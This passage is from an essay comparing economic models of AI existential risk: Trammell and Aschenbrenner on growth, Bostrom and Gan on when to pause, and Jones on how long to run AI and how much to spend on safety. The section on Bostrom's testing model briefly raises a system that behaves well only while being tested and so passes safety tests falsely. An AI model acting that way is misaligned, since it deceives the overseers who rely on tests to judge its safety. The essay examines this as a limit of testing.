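| Step risk, best policy, after society has started to give up consumption for safety | ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1) | ζ = 1 + β/(γ − 1) | ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1) |

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold in the last row is 5, so acceleration lowers total risk even when speed is very dangerous. The planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety, and that spending protects against everything under development at the time. This is reasonable for some precautions, such as a city monitoring its wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every risky biology experiment at once. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and running the experiments at the same time does not make that equipment cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared protection, so this row is much weaker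 evidence for acceleration than the rows on state risk.

Slowing down and stopping also have different effects. If all the danger comes from steps, stopping is safest because the remaining steps never happen. Slowing down only postpones them, and when ζ is 1 it leaves the total risk unchanged.

When both kinds of danger are present, the safest speed can lie between the fastest and the slowest. In the two-year example above, suppose there is no safety research and ζ is 2, so that the step part halves when the path takes twice as long. The cumulative hazard over a path of T years is then 0.05 × T + 0.60/T, which is lowest when T is about 3.5. The chance of catastrophe is 29 percent on that path, compared with 33 percent on the two-year path and 43 percent on a ten-year path.

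In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focus on this safest growth rate. They conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Society has to trade consumption against survival only when growth exceeds that rate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the qualification that matters most for AI. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases step risk, and the safest growth rate is finite. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

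Nobody has measured ζ for AI. A value above 1 seems plausible if fast development leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives. Gan points out that such a value would also mean that a laboratory rushing to catch up after a pause could undo some of the pause's benefit.

### What if safety does not keep up?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous. In this case the hazard is A × x, where x now stands for safety policies and tools that improve over time regardless of how technology develops. They set x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster progress.

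If technology stands still (k = 0), the total hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If k is 0.5, the total is 2 and survival falls to 14 percent. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and survival is impossible.

Slower is always safer in this example because safety improves with time, however fast AI develops, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety improves as technology and wealth grow, so a society that develops more slowly takes longer to become safe. AI safety probably depends on both time and technological progress, since researchers need time to think and test but also learn from working with better models. But the wealth effect looks too slow to help much during a rapid AI takeoff. In the simulation, the hazard does not start to fall for 25 years, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4 percent a year. AI that greatly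 accelerated economic growth would speed up this decline, but it could also raise the danger before safety policy had time to respond.

The other main objection is that governments will not follow the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. They reply that policy does not have to be ideal now. If governments will eventually weigh consumption against safety sensibly, growth still makes that happen sooner. Slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough and for long enough to outweigh this benefit.

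Markets and governments will probably keep spending too little on preventing human extinction. A country that pays for prevention gets only a small share of the benefit, and most of the people who would gain are not yet born. An Australian minister's lecture, published by the Australian Treasury (2026), gives both reasons.

A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that in an economy run by AI, the AI may never take the necessary precautions if developers fix its values before anyone realizes that growth is increasing the risk.

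*High risk, low reward* raised a different objection to the 2020 model. According to an online *Summary*, that model made consumption the source of danger, although the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model withstands this criticism because technology directly raises the hazard in it. But they still assume that society can always make itself safe enough by giving up consumption, which is doubtful if nobody knows how to control an AI, however much society spends.

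The model's conclusion also applies only to speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. They support regulating the use of dangerous technologies and favor measures against existential risk that are sufficiently targeted and do little to slow general progress. A slowdown limited to the most capable AI systems would be targeted, but its effect on general progress would depend on how much of the world's future progress relies on those systems.

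## Where in development a pause is worth most

A pause of a given length can improve safety a lot at one stage of development and very little at another. Bostrom's basic timing model leaves this out, because in it safety improves at the same rate every year. In a more detailed version, Bostrom finds that developers should often hurry to build AGI and then pause before releasing it. Gan finds that a pause usually does the most good early, before the fastest and most dangerous part of development.

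### Bostrom's two phases

Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and large-scale release. During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker predecessors of AGI, and Bostrom assumes that they cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress is rapid early in Phase 2 and slows as researchers run out of easier problems.

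The table shows the stages of the pause. The last column applies the basic model's stopping rule to each stage, assuming 3 percent discounting and that life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Bostrom's own results also include curved utility, which lowers these thresholds somewhat.

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Share of risk left at end of stage | Keep waiting while risk is above |
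|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.6 months | 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 3.6 months to 1.3 years | 25% | 52% | 12% |
| 1.3 to 6.3 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% | 37% or 25% |
| After 6.3 years | 2% | Falls slowly | 53% |

Because the threshold jumps whenever progress slows, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and research cuts that risk by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives. The risk is about 30 percent when the pause starts and 15 percent after 1.3 years of pausing. Another year would remove only a tenth of the remaining risk, so the planner launches.

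If today's risk is 20 percent instead, the best pause is 3.6 months. If AGI is 20 years away, the best pause is only 3.6 months even if today's risk is 99 percent, because two decades of research will have reduced the risk to 12 percent.

### When it pays to hurry

Bostrom next lets the planner shorten or skip Phase 1. A year of Phase 1 removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk, while the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 percent. A planner who wants to limit the total delay does better to put it where it reduces risk fastest.

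The launch dates below come from Bostrom's results, counted in years from today. The risks at launch follow from his rates of progress.

| Default time to AGI, and yearly fall in risk until then | Risk today | Best launch if AGI date is fixed | Best launch if Phase 1 can be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 10% | 20% | 5.3 years, at 8% risk | 1.3 years, at 10% risk |
| 5 years, 10% | 50% | 6.3 years, at 15% risk | 4.1 years, at 20% risk |
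| 20 years, 5% | 50% | 20.9 years, at 10% risk | 1.3 years, at 26% risk |
| 20 years, 5% | 95% | 21.3 years, at 18% risk | 10 years, at 32% risk |

In the first row, the planner would build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This would bring the launch forward by four years and raise the risk by only about two percentage points. Bostrom summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

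The third row is harder to accept, because the planner takes a 26 percent chance of killing everyone instead of 10 percent to launch almost 20 years sooner. On the model's mortality figures, about 40 percent of the people alive today would die before the later launch, which justifies the extra risk.

Hurrying also makes sense only if the pause then happens. If a competitor forced an immediate release in the first row, a planner who had skipped Phase 1 would launch at 20 percent risk, compared with 12 percent for one who had taken the full five years. The model also assumes that the burst of safety progress is equally large regardless of how much preparation came before it. But researchers might need years of work on weaker systems to learn how to use the real one well.

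Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since technical difficulty and competition largely determine it. People may have more control over the pause. The results that assume a fixed AGI date are therefore probably more useful to a government or a company.

### If the death rate changes

The harm done by pausing depends on how many people die during the pause, and AI that falls just short of AGI could change that number. It might help people make biological weapons, or give rival countries so much to gain or lose that they go to war. It might also produce better medicine, but new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. Bostrom therefore thinks a sudden change in mortality would more likely be a rise than a fall, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

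Suppose AGI is available now, with a risk of 80 percent, and safety progress falls to 5 percent a year after the first 1.3 years. The best pause is 6.3 years if the death rate stays normal during the pause, 2.6 years if it doubles, and 18 years if it falls to the level that Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the same fall in mortality lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The pause does not lengthen further because the planner still discounts the future. In the main case, the planner loses 5.5 percent of the value of a launch for each year of waiting, 2.5 percent from deaths and 3 percent from discounting. Almost eliminating deaths reduces this loss only to about 3.1 percent. With low mortality and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause is 14.9 years.

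At the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent, the yearly loss is about 3.8 percent, which is closer to the low-mortality case than to Bostrom's main one. The longer waits in the low-mortality case are therefore probably the better guide for a pause in the next few years.

If the planner expects medical progress soon, it could be worth planning a much later launch now, before that progress arrives. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a 10-year delay does now.

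### Letting tests decide

In the models discussed so far, the planner knows the risk at every date. Bostrom's last model drops that assumption, so safety work also helps the planner find out how dangerous the system is.

The starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, whatever the starting risk. Researchers run a new test each time the risk falls to 80 percent of its level at the last test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

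A single test can change the planner's estimate a lot. If AGI is available now, the average of the seven risks starts at 50 percent and falls to 40 percent by the first test, a little over two months later. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass then lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

The best plan is now a policy for choosing whether to launch or wait, given the date and the test results so far. Bostrom finds it by working backward from a distant final date in steps of 0.05 years. At each step the planner compares the value of launching on present beliefs with the value of waiting, which takes into account the chance that the next test will change those beliefs.

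Without tests, the best plan in this example is to launch after 3.9 years, whatever the true starting risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if that risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. A fixed date cannot match the wait to the risk in this way, because the planner does not know the true risk at the outset.

The next table compares the best plans with and without tests. Bostrom describes the seven values as the risks when AGI arrives, but his results fit only if they are the risks today, before any progress in Phase 1.

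| Time to AGI, and yearly fall in risk after 1.3 years of pause | Average pause without and with tests | Average risk at launch without and with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5% | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9% and 20.6% | 3.6% |
| None, 10% | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1% and 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 years, 10% | 3.6 and 3.0 months | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.1% |

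Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. In the second row, it raises the average risk at launch but still leaves people better off, because systems that pass their tests launch much sooner.

The gains are small partly because the tests are few and weak. They can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not reliably a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They also become rare when the planner might need them. In the first row, the second test comes after about seven months, the third after 1.7 years and the fourth after about six years. Real tests might be more useful, especially if they showed researchers what to fix.

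Real tests could also be less informative than those in the model, which assumes that a dangerous system fails at a known rate and that each result is new evidence. A system that behaved well only while researchers were testing it would pass repeatedly, and the planner would wrongly become more confident that it was safe. Bostrom adds that tests are worth little unless decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

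### What one month of pause is worth

Gan studies when to pause within the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate software engineering. The AI Futures Project judges that, at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Capability rises slowly for about a year and then accelerates, because compute doubles every six months and stronger models speed up research on their successors. Capability covers the second half of its range in just the last three months, and three quarters of the risk falls in those months. At full speed, half the risk at any moment is state risk, which comes from the current model, and half is step risk, which comes from building a stronger one.

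Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. When the laboratory uses its usual 5 percent of compute for this research, a month of it lowers all later hazards by 8.3 percent. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to match another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside safety assessments could cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

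Now suppose that the laboratory pauses for a month and then resumes its old path at its old pace. The pause has one benefit and one cost:

- The extra knowledge lowers all the hazard still ahead. If a month of research lowers later hazards at the continuous rate m, and the cumulative hazard still ahead is A, the saving is about m × A.
- The current model remains in use for another month. Step risk stops during the pause, but state risk continues. Call this hazard of standing still w.

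The value of the month is therefore

v = m × A − w.

At the start, m is 0.0861 and w is 0.0024. A is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The value of a one-month pause is then 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117, which means it removes about 8 percent of all the danger in the scenario. The table repeats this calculation through the 18 months, using Gan's formulas.

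| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saving from a month of research (m × A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause turns negative at month 15.9, when two thirds of the danger is still ahead. This is mainly because a pause means living with the current model, whose monthly hazard is by then about 35 times what it was at the start.

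This turning point depends on how the laboratory uses its compute during the pause. If it moves its capability researchers' share into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8. The turning point does not depend on the 75 percent figure, because halving every hazard in the scenario would halve both the benefit and the harm of pausing.

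Timing can matter a lot for longer pauses. For a 12-month pause that moves the freed compute to safety research, Gan's formula gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the pause begins at once, 31 percent if it begins at month 12 and 50 percent if it begins at month 15. Starting at month 17 would raise the chance to about 81 percent, so waiting until the danger is obvious could be worse than not pausing at all.

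In practice, compute would keep growing during a pause, and a laboratory that returned to its usual research effort would develop faster than before. Gan finds that even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the faster laboratory then spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe. Both results assume that step risk rises only in proportion to speed.

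### When a later pause is better

A pause might be worth more later in development, because stronger models could make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from early models might not apply to later ones. Gan tests both reasons with the same 12-month pause. The laboratory then resumes its original path, so every later advance comes a year late.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives the whole takeoff | Best month to start | Fall in chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Fall at best start |
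|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. By month 9.2, a month of research produces about 39 percent more knowledge that will survive to the end, while only about 6 percent of the danger has passed. Even then, starting the pause later lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

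If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, fading alone moves the best start for a pause to month 21.3, although the gain is only about one point. If productivity also rises, the best start is month 26.1 and the gain is about six points. A cap on monthly danger can rule out some of these dates.

The case for pausing first is strongest for a long pause, because a year of research removes so much of the hazard that higher productivity could remove little more. But for a one-month pause, Gan's formula gives a best start around month 12 or 13 if productivity triples, even if no knowledge fades.

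### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

The most important difference between Bostrom's model and Gan's is when the danger arises. In Bostrom's model, it all comes at launch, so safety work done at the last moment protects against all of it. In Gan's model, it builds up throughout development, so a late pause comes after some of the harm that an earlier one could have prevented.

At the start of Gan's scenario, standing still adds a hazard of about 2.8 percent a year, close to the 2.5 percent yearly death rate in Bostrom's model. By the end of the full-speed path, the added hazard is about 0.6 a month. If all the danger in Gan's scenario came at the final moment instead, rising productivity alone would make the latest possible pause the best one.

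They also disagree about how much easier safety research becomes. Bostrom assumes that its pace jumps at least elevenfold when AGI arrives. Gan keeps the pace constant in the main case and at most triples it in other cases. But Gan's constant rate, a fall of 8.3 percent a month or about 64 percent a year, is already almost as fast as Bostrom's burst. In effect, Gan assumes that AI able to automate software engineering is already advanced enough for safety researchers to study, while Bostrom assumes they have to wait for AGI itself.

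Bostrom assumes that all early safety work keeps its value, so fading knowledge does not explain the difference. If early work lost some of its value, the case for pausing late would be even stronger.

Bostrom advises hurrying through Phase 1. He counts the ordinary deaths and the impatience that build up over years of development, so shortening that phase saves lives. Gan's timing comparison includes only the chance of an AI catastrophe during the takeoff, and every pause in it lasts the same 12 months, so it gives no reason to reach the takeoff sooner.

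Gan's month 0 also lies in the future, when AI can automate software engineering. A developer could therefore hurry to that point, as Bostrom suggests, and then pause there, as Gan suggests. The two would still disagree about whether to go on to AGI before pausing. The right choice depends on whether lessons from the weaker system would carry over to AGI, and on whether developers could keep AGI under control while they studied it.

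## How long to run risky AI, and how much to spend on safety

Bostrom's timing models measure the benefits of AI mainly in years of life, while economists more often measure them in consumption. Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept to get rich faster. In a second paper, he asks how much income it should give up to reduce that risk.

### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposes that an advanced AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a chance d of extinction for each year of use. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. Humanity survives with probability e^(−dT), and the survivors then consume c = c0 × e^(gT) a year forever. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner therefore maximizes

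e^(−dT) × u(c0 × e^(gT)),

where u is the utility of a year of life and being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

Running the AI for one more year makes everyone richer by a fraction g, but it also brings a chance d of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

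v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as g is greater than d × v(c), so the planner stops when

v(c) = g/d.

US regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for yearly consumption per person, so v starts at 6. If g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, while the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent, so the planner keeps running AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

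How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. Set today's consumption at 1. With logarithmic utility, v = 6 + ln(c), so ln(c) has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. With a curvature of 2, v = 7c − 1, so consumption only has to reach 11/7, or 1.57, which takes 4.5 years. These results match the ones in Jones's table:

| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
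|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40.0 years | 54.6 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Curvature affects when the planner stops the AI, but not whether the planner starts it. Since v is 6 today, starting the AI is worthwhile only if g/d is above 6. With 10 percent growth, the yearly risk must be below about 1.7 percent, so the planner never runs an AI with a 2 percent risk at any of these curvatures.

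### Why curvature matters so much

With a curvature of 2, Jones's utility function is u = 7 − 1/c. Life at today's average US consumption (c = 1) scores 6, and life with infinite consumption would score 7. Growth could therefore add at most 1 point, a sixth of today's score, while extinction would lose all 6. With logarithmic utility, growth could raise the score without limit.

If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 50 percent, up from 33 percent. The total risk rises because the planner uses the safer AI for so much longer. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner runs it for 11 years and accepts a total risk of about 5 percent. The total never goes much above that at this curvature, whatever the growth rate or the yearly risk.

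In Jones's second model, the planner decides whether to adopt an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction when adopted. The planner adopts it if that risk is below a cutoff. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and for one that brings infinite consumption immediately.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
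|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2, replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9 percent to 7.1 percent. The second figure would be 1/7, or 14.3 percent, if the economy didn't grow without AI. Ordinary growth halves it because people who survive without AI will become much richer anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Its planner may prefer not to develop AI if some extinction risk is unavoidable, unless utility has no upper limit.

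Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving deaths lowers the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. That makes the future worth about a third more, which justifies a risk of about 25 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality is in the same units as existential risk and is not subject to the ceiling on the value of consumption. If AI cut the death rate to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400, the highest acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would be about 50 percent, even with 10 percent growth and no singularity.

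So someone who thinks AI will mainly produce more goods should accept very little risk, while someone who thinks it will greatly slow aging can accept a lot. Jones admits that this analysis treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and assuming so would lower the cutoffs. Giving more weight to future generations would also change them.

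### Growth without AI, and the option of pausing

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the danger over the years of use. With a curvature of 1.01 and 10 percent growth under AI, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another.

The stopping condition for logarithmic utility shows why. If g0 is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate, the planner now stops when

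v(c) = (g − g0)/d − g0/ρ.

The first term is smaller than before because AI adds only 8 points of growth instead of 10. The second term accounts for the growth that people could have had without AI, which extinction would also destroy. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 7.6, and the planner runs the AI for 16 years instead of 40. With a rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is exactly 6, so the planner has no reason to start.

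If the economy also grows without AI, a planner with a curvature of 2 switches on an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk only if the discount rate is above 7 percent. Jones's 4.5 years therefore depends on the assumption that there is no growth without AI. Ordinary growth matters less when AI brings faster growth. At 30 percent growth under AI and a 5 percent discount rate, ordinary growth shortens the best run only from about 5 years to 3.6.

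Houlden also lets the planner pause first, so that safety research can lower the yearly risk. A six-month pause that cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent changed the value of the future by between a loss of about 0.4 percent and a gain of 3.27 percent. Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of pausing cut the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In the original results, the best pauses included 5 and 13 years when curvature was low, but in many other cases it was best not to pause.

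Some of those zeros were wrong. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had settled on choices that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that corrected code gave pauses above zero in some of these cases. The best pause can be long. In one case, growth under AI is 30 percent, the curvature is 2, the discount rate is 1 percent, and the risk starts at 1 percent a year and falls by about a tenth each year. The best plan in this model is then to pause for about 23 years and run the AI for 7. If pausing were impossible, the best plan would be to run it for about one year.

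This fits the rest of the model better than the original zeros did. Curvature makes extra growth less valuable compared with survival, and a low discount rate means that benefits lose little value when they are delayed, so a planner with both should be patient.

### How far to trust the stopping rule

The answers are very sensitive to v, the value of a year of life. In the later paper on safety spending, Jones puts US consumption per person at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers v from 6 to about 4.5. Under logarithmic utility, this change alone makes an AI with a 2 percent yearly risk worth running for 5 years rather than not at all. With a 1 percent risk, the best running time rises from 40 years to 55.

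The model also assumes that the planner knows d exactly, which nobody does. If d is equally likely to be 1 percent or 2 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility and no growth without AI, who has to choose in advance, runs the AI for about 7.5 years. A planner who knew the risk would run it for 40 years at 1 percent and not at all at 2 percent. Watching the AI run safely would not help much, because ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that d is 1 percent only from 50 percent to 52.5 percent. The planner would need other evidence, such as the safety tests in Bostrom's last model.

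Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2, a 1 percent risk and 10 percent growth, someone who consumes half the US average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to switch it on. The people who decide how to develop AI are mostly rich, so by this argument they should be unusually cautious. But they also stand to gain much more than average if AI succeeds, which may give them reason to be less cautious.

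### Spending to lower the risk

The stopping rule treats the danger as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that AI will be developed and that society can pay to make it safer.

The model has one period, lasting perhaps ten years, with a single chance of extinction at the end. Society has income y and spends x of it on safety, leaving c = y − x to consume. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth V, and β is a discount factor. The planner maximizes

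u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar buys as much by lowering the risk as it would have bought in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c) × c).

The first factor, η (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk that remains. The third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000. For a deliberately low estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

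For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

δ = δ0 × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)).

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and T is now the number of years before the danger arrives. Effectiveness, ξ (xi), is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ0 is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, T is 10 and the curvature is 2. Spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

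In this case, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, optimal spending falls to 7.2 percent of GDP, because each dollar buys less safety. If it would remove 80 percent, optimal spending also falls, to 12.5 percent, because society can remove most of that risk with less money. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

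### A problem with the units

These shares are too high for the risks that Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. After discounting and allowing for the ten years people will already have lived, Jones values the rest of an average life at roughly 120 years of consumption. In the model, consumption equals GDP when nobody spends on safety. A third of a percent of 120 years is 0.4 years, so the plan costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth.

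The cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption lost to it. Jones avoids this mistake in the introduction, saying that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death and then spreading that sum over 10 to 20 years to get 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That is an upper limit on spending to remove the whole risk, but the model recommends spending more to remove a third of it.

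Counting all ten years of lost consumption gives the results below. The other inputs are the same as in Jones's main case.

| Removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Jones's answer for a 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk | Corrected, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0 | 8.8% | 12.5% |

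Jones's figures would be right if the risk were ten times as high as the paper's. In the corrected main case, the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 42 cents' worth of extra survival, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent.

The case for large spending therefore depends on a risk well above 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Under the main assumption about how effective spending is, those estimates would justify spending about 8 or 16 percent of GDP a year. But a 1 percent risk does not justify large spending for a society that counts only people alive today. The headline figure of at least 1 percent of GDP a year, which Jones bases on risks of 2 percent or less, therefore looks too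 high.

### Effectiveness that nobody has measured

Even with the units corrected, the answer depends on ξ. If ξ is 20 percent instead of 50, the break-even risk rises from 2.4 percent to about 7 percent. There is no data on ξ, because nobody has spent anything like a year's GDP on AI safety, and the effect of a smaller sum is as hard to measure as the yearly safety progress in Bostrom's model.

Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), a set of lecture slides, that spending $100 billion on safety is easy to justify. That is about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or roughly $300 for each American. With each life valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 3 in 100,000, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. In Jones's main case it would lower the chance by only a little over 1 in 100,000, but if the starting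 risk were 5 percent it would lower it by nearly 6 in 100,000.

The formula may understate the benefit of the first $100 billion. It makes a dollar only slightly less productive after society has spent a tenth of a year's GDP, but the cheapest safety work may be far better value than the average. The formula may also overstate the benefit of spending if there are too few capable researchers to use the money or if their work also makes AI more powerful. A planner could find out by starting with a modest budget and seeing what it produced, but the model fixes one spending rate for the whole period.

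The model also doesn't show when to spend within the period, or what else to give up besides consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies both questions for a single laboratory, which can take compute for safety either from its customers or from research on stronger models. Taking it from research also slows development. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, and most of the extra safety work comes early. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous version. In Jones's earlier growth model, society waits to get richer first, but that would be too late in Gan's model because the danger ends with the takeoff.

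### Who would pay

Jones's planner spends on behalf of everyone who benefits. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that Jones does not say who would pay. Countries may wait for one another to fund safety research, and if one slows its own AI development instead, the others might speed up theirs.

Chevalier tests the idea against asteroid defense, which also protects people everywhere. She roughly estimates that US spending of about $3 billion cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 12 in a million. That is about $0.75 million for each American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. The technology works and most Americans support it, so public opposition cannot explain the gap.

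This is evidence of what governments do, not what they should do. Chevalier herself accepts that society should invest significantly in AI safety. Asteroid defense is also an easier case than AI safety in almost every respect. Astronomers can calculate the danger from a given asteroid, engineers have shown they can deflect one, and nobody profits from increasing the danger. AI companies do profit from developing AI quickly, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they create, but the government would still have to decide how much to spend on safety without knowing how much each dollar achieves.

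## Whose lives are counted, and how that changes the answer

Jones's safety budget and Bostrom's launch dates are based only on the interests of people alive today. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. Switching between the two views can change the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting centuries, even if beliefs about AI stay the same.

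### Ten months or ten million years

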